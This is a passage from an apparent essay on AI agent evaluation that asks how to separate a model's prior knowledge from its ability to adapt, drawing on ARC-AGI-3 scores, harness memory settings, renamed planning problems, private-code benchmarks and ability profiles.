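So in nine of the 15 cases, models made the mistake despite having the relevant knowledge, and in the other six they lacked it. Paglieri and colleagues give the staircase as a leading example of the gap between knowing and doing, but four of the six models that climbed it had not recognised in the quiz that they should avoid it. Knowledge also wasn't always necessary to avoid a mistake, since Gemini 1.5 Flash never overate even though it lacked the knowledge that overeating is dangerous.

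These figures are too few, and the models too old, to support a general estimate. The business tests provide no comparable figures because their designers did not quiz the agents on the relevant facts. Published accounts of failed runs help, but researchers choose striking examples, and nobody knows how typical these are. Many of the failures also fit neither category. Knowing more about the game or the trade would not help an agent make out a wall on the screen or keep track of the date.

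The published results therefore don't show how often agents fail because they lack knowledge and how often they fail to use knowledge they have. Evaluators could find out by extending BALROG's method. After each serious mistake, they could present the same situation to a fresh copy of the model, without hinting that anything is wrong, and ask what it would do. If the copy avoids the mistake, the agent probably had the knowledge but lost track of it during the run. If the copy makes the same mistake but can state the relevant fact when asked directly, it has the knowledge but fails to recognize that it applies.

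## How do agents fare where their knowledge does not apply?

An agent that fails at NetHack or at running a vending machine may have relevant knowledge that it didn't use. By contrast, the ARC Prize Foundation designed the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 so that agents would have almost nothing useful to remember. At the test's launch in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one official setup and 62.7% in another. Either models had become much better at adapting, or the games were no longer unfamiliar to them.

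### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time. Depending on the game, the choices include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. A model knows from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to find out by acting what winning involves and what the keys do. Later levels combine the rules introduced in earlier ones.

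According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the game designers could not use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go", and could rely only on core knowledge priors. The foundation identifies each game by a code such as ls20 and keeps its informal name private, because the name might give away the aim. Everyone starts with something like the plain blocks that slowed down Dubey and colleagues' players.

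The foundation checked that the games differed from one another by comparing the programs needed to solve them. Suppose two games each take a 1,000-line program. If a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer could solve both, the games probably shared too much. Chollet's formula uses the same idea, that whatever two solutions have in common shortens the joint program. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to the thousands of existing video games, but this check doesn't measure that.

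The foundation published 25 of the 135 games and kept the other 110 hidden. It uses half of the hidden games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and the other half for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did in ARC-AGI-2, where the public and hidden sets were statistically alike.

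### Scoring against people

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people on each game. It considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent completes the level in a actions, its score is:

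S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. One that takes 40 scores only 25%, because squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error. One that takes 16 would score 156% without the cap, so it gets 115%. (The equation printed in the paper also squares the cap, but the paper's text gives the limit as 115%.) Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Official runs stop an agent when it reaches five times the baseline, here 100 actions.

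Later levels count for more in a game's score. Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 29%. The final result is the average over all games.

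The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true of people as a group, but few individuals could do it. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The figures for all 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or about 42%. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%.

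A model that scores 100% therefore performs well above the average person, at least on this scale. The comparison also favours people, because the foundation dropped or revised games that people found too hard but did not do the same for models. These two points explain little of why the launch scores were so low. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

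### From 0.5% to 99.9%

| Published in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

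The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. Leading models reason privately before they give a visible reply. The standard harness discards this reasoning after each action and passes on only the notes that the model wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, which developers call "compaction".

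Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on the harness. The official harness of the time did not keep the model's reasoning between moves, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which left room for about 40 pictures of the game at most, since each picture has 4,096 cells. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

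Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings that any customer can use fair, as long as testers report them and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the model's results at six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Even at "none", the adapter score was 34 points higher than the best standard score. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort.

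In the shop example, the harness supplied knowledge of the trade through a built-in table of markups. Neither harness here contains facts about the games, and both run the same model, so a difference in prior knowledge can't explain the gap. The harnesses differ in how well they let Astra retain what it learns during the run. With the standard harness, Astra must write notes before every move because it otherwise forgets what it has learned. ARC Prize defends this harness on the grounds that a future artificial general intelligence should manage despite the restriction, and that a shared interface makes models comparable. But if the aim is to measure adaptation, the reliance on notes seems like one of Messick's irrelevant difficulties, unless the agent will have to work under the same restriction in practice.

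The choice of harness can also affect which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but Faisal reports no adapter score for Fable, so it isn't clear which adapts better when both have memory.

### Harnesses built for the games

Other teams wrote harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Their results are harder to interpret because the developers' understanding of the games may have gone into the harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their 99% came from public games. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result, whereas the human testers had one attempt each. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's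 score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, AVO.

A specially built harness appears to help with some new games and be useless in others. Before launch, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at zero in another. The foundation concluded that success on games the builders had seen does not carry over to unseen ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the game with the 97.1% score wasn't among the three the builders had seen.

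Hand-built help can make an agent perform worse. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry from mid-2026 by the company Tufa Labs, which ran a fairly small open model and let it write its own code. The team found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance, and credited its progress to better underlying models and to images. Tufa Labs later won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs without an internet connection.

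### Mistaking a new game for an old one

The low scores from early 2026 are useful because the foundation published records of how models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

Both models kept interpreting the new games as old ones, and their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, among others. They formed theories of a whole game from a resemblance on the screen, then wasted actions testing them. In ls20, which is about combining keys, GPT-5.5 treated the game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks, and scored zero. It was applying accurate knowledge of a different game, as Gemini did when it looked for tea in Pokémon Blue.

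A more common problem than knowledge of old games was that a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Claude had noticed by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it. It never worked out that it had to use the two together, and it also scored zero.

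Some early success was misleading too. Claude finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to push objects into place, but Claude kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Any test that scores only results has this weakness, since a level completed for the wrong reason gets the same score as one completed with understanding. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this by giving later levels more weight.

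The two models went wrong in different ways. Claude tended to settle on a theory early and act on it whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the correct one, but didn't stick to it. In a game about mirror images, it identified the reflection but then turned to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. First, GPT-5.5 doesn't normally return its reasoning, so ARC Prize used a special mode that asked it to describe how it understood the game, which may invite comparisons with games it knows. Second, the official harness discarded private reasoning after every move. A player that has to interpret the screen from scratch each time might well see Tetris on one move and Pong on the next, even if it could have settled on an answer with a better memory. OpenAI gave this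 explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion after reading ARC Prize's analysis, and it probably applies to some of GPT-5.5's as well.

Still, memory can't be the whole explanation. Claude's belief about teleporting did harm because it persisted from one level to the next. An agent that remembered everything but never questioned its first impression would repeat the mistake more consistently.

### Did Astra adapt, or had it practised?

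GPT-6 Astra's replays look very different. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how long each mechanism was and which steps remained. ARC Prize also ran it with PRO-LONG, the searchable log that had helped GPT-5.6 in NetHack, and let it write code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding its way, then added one for fighting and one for predicting where patrols would move. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw.

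With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people, even after they could finish the games.

The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. By comparison, the foundation had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. Action efficiency leaves out the cost of computing between moves because it measures only how much experience a player needs.

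None of this rules out training on similar games. Developers had known what the games looked like since a preview in July 2025, and a model could generate and play many imitations, as probably happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The foundation says it wants to discount systems trained on such imitations. It can enforce this for a harness, which it can read, but not for a closed model, because it can't inspect the training. Astra's low action counts don't show whether it was trained this way.

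The effect of the standard harness is weak evidence of adaptation. When Astra lost its reasoning after every move, its score fell by more than a third even at its best setting. If it had known each game's rules beforehand, the loss should have lowered its score only slightly, because it could have recalled the rules again. But a model that had practised on many imitations would still have to remember which rules this particular game used, so the drop is not evidence against practice on similar games.

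The foundation's estimates of how few actions each game takes for a player who fully understands it could provide better evidence. The foundation has compared these estimates with the best that first-time players managed on each level, and the difference is roughly the number of actions used for exploring. An agent that regularly came close to the estimates must have been lucky or have had a good idea of the rules before it started. Comparing agents with the median tester is much less informative, because an agent can use half as many actions as that person and still do plenty of exploring.

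Testers could also keep a game's logic but change its format, for example by swapping the square grid for hexagons or describing each scene in invented symbols. If Astra had learned general ways of exploring, its score should fall about as much as people's scores do. A much larger fall would suggest that it had learned the original format. This is the same idea as replacing the digits in ARC puzzles, but with human players to show how much harder the change makes the game.

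Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The test will provide some evidence of how well models adapt, because those released before it will have had little deliberate practice on it. But it is meant to require invention, so a low score might mean that a model can't invent things, not that it adapts badly. New games like the current ones, but in a different format, would test adaptation more directly.

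The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. A shopkeeper deals with less predictable suppliers and has no defined point at which the task is complete.

### Familiar problems under unfamiliar names

An evaluator can also disguise a problem that models know well. In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise, a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. The problem file lists every legal action with its required conditions and effects. Renaming the blocks and actions throughout doesn't change the solution, so a solver that relied only on the stated rules would do equally well on both versions.

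Language models do worse where their knowledge does not apply. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. It solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but 52.8% when the names were replaced with ordinary but misleading words, so that picking up a block became "attack", and 37.3% when they were replaced with random strings. The misleading words may have done less harm than the random strings because words are easier to keep track of, or because the misleading version had already been published and o1-preview had seen it.

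Newer models lose less performance when familiar names are removed. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave GPT-5 harder problems from eight domains. It solved 205 of 360, one more than LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program. When random strings replaced every name, GPT-5 solved about 150, roughly a quarter fewer. Renaming does not affect LAMA because it never uses the meanings of names.

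That quarter is probably an overestimate of how much GPT-5 owed to familiar names, because long random strings are also harder to copy and track, as they would be for people. It is at least as interesting that GPT-5 still solved many long problems when the rules it was given were all it knew about the domain. However, it had read a great deal about planning in general, and renaming doesn't remove that knowledge.

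Epoch AI keeps the game in its Mystery Game Puzzles benchmark secret, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare for the test. But outsiders can't judge how much the game resembles others that a model has read about.

Knowledge of a similar game can help an agent play a new one. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. The model could not have learned the new game's details in training, but it had presumably read a lot about the original. In the same month, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. One win is weak evidence, and the two harnesses treated the model's memory differently, but the contrast suggests that an agent can still use much of its knowledge in some new games.

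### Code that no model has read

Most work that is new to an agent is new in this milder way. SWE-bench Pro, the set of software tasks on which harnesses changed scores by nearly ten points, includes a direct comparison between public and private code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), of Scale AI, took 731 of its tasks from public projects and another 276 from private codebases they had obtained from start-ups. They chose public projects whose licences require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms, because they expected AI companies to be wary of training on them.

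| Model | Public code | Private code | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |

Claude solved about a fifth fewer tasks in private code than in public code, and GPT-5 about a third fewer. With only 276 private tasks, chance could plausibly explain Claude's drop but is unlikely to explain GPT-5's. Some of the difference may be unrelated to familiarity, because a start-up's code may be messier than a popular public project's, or its tasks may be harder. Ruling this out would require comparing how long the two sets of tasks take a programmer who has seen neither.

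Even taken at face value, these drops are modest compared with how low agents scored on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. An agent in a private codebase has never seen the code, but it knows the programming language, the common libraries and the usual causes of bugs. It lacks local context, such as which of two similar functions the company still uses, but it can often find that out by reading the files. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent has to discover what a key does before it can make any plan.

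## Can knowledge and adaptation be scored separately?

GPT-5 scored 8.2 points lower on SWE-bench Pro's private code than on its public code. Even if familiarity with the public code explained the whole drop, the same knowledge could add far more or far less than 8.2 points to another agent's score, depending on what else that agent can do.

### Why subtraction fails

Suppose testers could make an agent's knowledge and adaptability each weak or strong, and gave all four versions the same test. The scores here are invented.

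| | Weak adaptation | Strong adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak knowledge | 10 | 25 |
| Strong knowledge | 20 | 70 |

Knowledge adds 10 points to an agent that adapts badly (20 − 10) and 45 points to one that adapts well (70 − 25). Adaptation adds 15 points to an agent without the knowledge (25 − 10) and 50 points to one with it (70 − 20). The larger figures add up to 95 points, although the best version scores only 60 more than the worst. The smaller figures add up to 25, which leaves 35 of those 60 points unexplained.

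Those 35 points appear only when an agent has both strengths. For example, an agent running a shop may know that hot-water bottles sell in winter, but it gains nothing from this unless it also keeps track of the season and changes its stock. Using ratios instead of differences doesn't solve the problem either, because knowledge multiplies the score by 2 in one column and by 2.8 in the other.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among its contributors in 1953. Add the contributors one at a time, note how much each one adds, and average over every possible order. With two contributors there are only two orders:

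Knowledge: (10 + 45) / 2 = 27.5

Adaptation: (15 + 50) / 2 = 32.5

The shares add up to the full 60 points, unlike either set of simple differences. But they are averages and don't predict what would happen to any particular agent. If the best version lost its knowledge, its score would drop from 70 to 25, a loss of 45 points rather than 27.5. Each share is the amount a strength adds on its own plus half of the joint 35 points, and the equal split is a convention. Someone could object that agents always acquire their prior knowledge before the run, so only one order is realistic, which would give knowledge 10 points and adaptation 50. The shares also apply only to this test and would change if its designers made the goods more familiar.

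Getting the four scores is harder than dividing them up. Nobody can remove what a leading model knows about retailing without changing anything else. Testers could instead invent an environment and give only some agents a manual for it, which adds knowledge in a controlled way. Weakening adaptation is less precise, because taking away an agent's memory, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness partly does, also makes it harder for the agent to use what it knows.

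### The same preparation for everyone

Another approach is to keep a single score and give every model the same preparation before the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this on 56 base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained further to become assistants. They studied what they call training on the test task, meaning any use of knowledge about a test's tasks to shape a model's training. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data without including any from the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

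They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices. Since newer models often use more computing power, they estimated the newer models' advantage with this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy and C is the computing power used to train it. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing, r, until log C reaches a threshold, c, and then rises at a rate of α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

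They then fine-tuned all the models (trained them a little further) on the same material. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples.

| Test | Newer models' lead, in points | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
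| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

(ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions and has nothing to do with Chollet's puzzles. HellaSwag tests common sense.)

The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already seen a lot of similar material. To test this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger older models. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, which was similar to the newer models' lead. When the copies and originals then received the same further training, the gap disappeared.

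The MMLU result is a particular problem for anyone who wants a separate knowledge score. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a different format, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, and their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers switched MMLU to it. So the newer models apparently led on MMLU because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more about the world for a given amount of computing power.

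Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. The comparison also shows a limit of the method, because a runner who has lived in the mountains for years still has an advantage over one who spends a month there. Similarly, a model already trained on a lot of text about a subject still has more knowledge of it than one that wasn't, even after both are trained on the same extra questions.

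In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks that each had at least 1,000 practice examples. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, using up to 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

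Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks' rankings of models agree. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. Average agreement rose from 0.52 without the preparation to 0.76 with it, which means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before preparation and 88% of the time after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only modestly before preparation, at 0.55, and this rose to 0.84.

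After equal preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the models' scores, up from 70% before it. This suggests that much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings comes from what each model happened to be trained on. Zhang and colleagues call a model's performance after equal preparation its "potential".

Potential differs slightly from adaptation as used here. A model shows potential by learning from thousands of examples as its weights change, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar shop has to learn from a few weeks of sales with its weights fixed. Potential and general knowledge also both rise with the computing power used in training, so the single factor probably contains a good deal of both. Nearly all of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

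The method is also hard to apply to leading agents. Many benchmarks no longer come with practice data, and some commercial developers don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models. An easier version would give each agent the same manual and the same number of practice runs. This would equalise their preparation less, but be closer to how an employer prepares new staff.

### Rating the questions first

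Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating the questions instead of the models. They use 18 scales for what a question demands, each from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Five scales cover knowledge: natural sciences, social sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied fields such as medicine and business, and everyday life. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, learning new concepts and modelling what other people think. The other two cover how long a question takes and how unusual it is. They also rate how hard the answer is to guess.

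The language model GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues select the questions whose demand for that knowledge is at least as high as any other demand. They plot the model's success rate at each level of this demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the selected questions correctly, but that figure depends on the mix of questions. If testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

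An evaluator can compare a full profile of all 18 abilities with the demands of a new question. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low and its surplus on the third doesn't help. This is also a plausible explanation for the 35 joint points in the earlier example. If most tasks in a test demand both knowledge and adaptation, an agent that is strong in only one will fail most of them. An evaluator can show this in a profile without deciding which strength deserves the credit.

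To predict whether a model will succeed, Zhou and colleagues mainly use an "assessor", a small program that learns from one model's past results how that model's success depends on the ratings. They compared assessors with predictors that work from the question's text, including fine-tuned language models. On questions similar to its training data, the assessor told successes from failures about as well as the best of these predictors, and its probabilities were considerably more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on, it was substantially better than the other predictors.

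That result is impressive, but "new" here means new to the assessor. The questions came from published benchmarks, which the language models may have seen in training. The scale for unusual questions is meant to allow for this, but it depends on GPT-4o's judgement of how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere. The assessor also uses all the ratings together, so its success doesn't show how well the knowledge or reasoning ratings would predict results on their own.

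The profiles don't yet contain a good measure of adaptation either. The closest scale, for learning and abstraction, correlates above 0.8 with two other scales across the questions, because existing benchmarks rarely test one of these abilities without the others. Every question is text with a single gradable answer. But an agent that runs a shop for a year faces demands that depend partly on its own earlier decisions, and nobody can rate those demands in advance.

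### Do knowledge and reasoning come apart?

Separate scores would be unnecessary if models that know more always reasoned better too. Across large groups of models, scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the results of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks and found one general factor.

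They also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which comes fairly close to measuring adaptation. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. Models' scores on the three tests correlated with their scores on the standard benchmarks, but the researchers conclude that the tests also measure something distinct. The strongest models matched or beat a small group of people when the cards were described in words. Weaker models that saw pictures of the cards often found the right rule and then stopped following it, or returned to a rule that had already failed.

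*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of creativity tests, ranks 83 models by creativity and compares that ranking with one for knowledge and one for reasoning. The correlation was 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that the paper uses to measure knowledge, and 0.55 with letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, which it uses to measure reasoning. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Models' creativity therefore seems to be about as closely related to knowledge as to reasoning, and neither ranking could replace the creativity score.

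Correlations like these can't show whether two abilities are the same. Rich schools tend to have both better orchestras and better football teams, but music and football are still different skills. Developers with more computing power likewise tend to build models that both know more and reason better. Zhou, in *ADELE technical blog*, argues for defining abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. One reason, given in the original paper, is that the factors researchers find can change within months as new models join the sample.

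Comparing versions of a model that differ in one way is more informative. Zhou and colleagues compared 15 models from three families and found that knowledge scores depended mostly on size. Scores for logical and quantitative reasoning, and for learning and abstraction, were higher in models trained to reason step by step before answering. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast on abstract grid puzzles. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer, by more than 20 percentage points on average.

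So knowledge and adaptation can be scored separately, at least on question-and-answer tests, but a single number may not capture either one. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), researchers tracked when a model became able to retrieve particular facts during training. Once it could retrieve a fact in one question format, they checked whether it could also do so in another by the expected time. It could pick the fact from a list of options in 72.3% of cases, but could complete a sentence with it in only 31.9%. A quiz on retail margins might therefore give quite different results depending on the question format.

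### From a banana to a Ferrari

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes et al., 2026) measures both a model's knowledge and how well it plays WikiRace. In this game, the player starts on one Wikipedia page, such as "Banana", and clicks links to reach another, such as "Ferrari". The benchmark's version for language models uses 549,232 pages. At each step, the model sees the titles of up to 50 links, the target and the pages it has visited, but not the text of the current page. It has up to 30 steps to reach the target. The shortest route is three or four steps in easy games, five or six in medium games and seven or eight in hard ones.

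| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 9.3% | 0.0% |

To measure knowledge separately, Ziomek and colleagues showed each model 1,000 pairs of pages and asked whether the first links directly to the second. Among non-reasoning models, those that did better on this quiz also won more games. But most of the reasoning models had higher win rates than their quiz results predicted, by up to 20 percentage points, a difference the researchers call the planning gap. One reasoning model, GPT-5 mini, had no such gap.

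Ziomek and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary but helps only up to a point, after which planning matters more. The first claim is easy to believe, since a player who has no idea what Ferrari is can only guess. The evidence for the second is weaker. The quiz results show that models with similar knowledge can differ a lot in success, so knowledge isn't enough. Showing that extra knowledge stops helping would require increasing a model's knowledge while keeping its planning the same, and finding that its success levels off. The quiz may also fail to test the knowledge that matters most. As they acknowledge, judging whether two given pages are connected is easier than thinking of pages that probably link to Ferrari. Some of the gap attributed to planning could therefore come from differences in how well models recall what they know.

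Their records of play support the emphasis on planning, specifically on changing a plan. Models usually began sensibly by heading for a broad topic with many links. When this failed, they often went back and forth between the same few pages, and in nearly all the cases that the researchers inspected, the model's reasoning identified the loop. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of hard games and won only about 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it didn't revisit one. This contrast exaggerates the harm done by loops, because lost games always last the full 30 steps, which gives the model more chances to revisit a page. Still, a lack of knowledge about Wikipedia isn't the main problem when a model identifies a loop but continues it.

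Practice helped much more with short routes than with long ones. Ziomek and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, to choose the link closest to the target. Its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% in easy games and from 1.3% to 4.6% in medium ones, but it won no hard games. The model practiced single moves, so these results may be weak evidence of what practice on whole games would achieve.

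### Reporting both quantities

Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing a model's ordinary score, which measures it as a ready-to-use system, alongside its score after equal preparation, which measures how good it could become. For agents, evaluators would also need a score from an unfamiliar environment. The invented shopkeepers, who each run a shop for twenty weeks, show how such a report could look.

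| Reported result | Recalling agent | Experimenting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop, agent as sold | $4,000 | $1,750 |
| Shop with goods that nobody has priced | $0 | $1,750 |
| The same unfamiliar shop, after both read the same price guide | $4,000 | $4,750 |

The first two rows use the same assumptions as before. In the third row, the guide's prices earn $200 a week. The recalling agent follows them throughout. The experimenting agent tries small changes to them for ten weeks, still earning $200 a week, and then earns $275 a week for the next ten, for a total of 10 × $200 + 10 × $275 = $4,750.

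The first row measures deployable competence and the second measures adaptation. The third shows an owner which agent would do better after some training, and here it reverses the ranking in the first row. These scores don't require an estimate of what each agent knew beforehand, as Chollet's formula would. But subtracting the second row from the first does not measure knowledge. The difference is $4,000 for the recalling agent and zero for the experimenting agent, yet the experimenting agent gains $3,000 from the price guide, so it can use knowledge when it has some.

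The rows are comparable only if the shops are equally difficult apart from their familiarity, which evaluators can check by having people who are new to both shops run them. Evaluators should also use the same harness in every row and report its memory settings, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If their budget allows, they should run each shop many times and publish the spread of scores.

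Finally, each row needs a statement of what the model may have seen in training, which only developers can provide at present. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should publish how much of a test appears in their training data, and found that most models come without these figures. Without them, an evaluator who labels a shop "unfamiliar" is partly guessing.

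## What predicts performance in human jobs: knowledge or general ability?

Employers face much the same problem as an evaluator comparing two shopkeeping agents. One applicant may already know the work, while another may be quicker to learn it. Psychologists have been comparing hiring test results with job performance for about a century, so there is a lot of data on the human version of the question.

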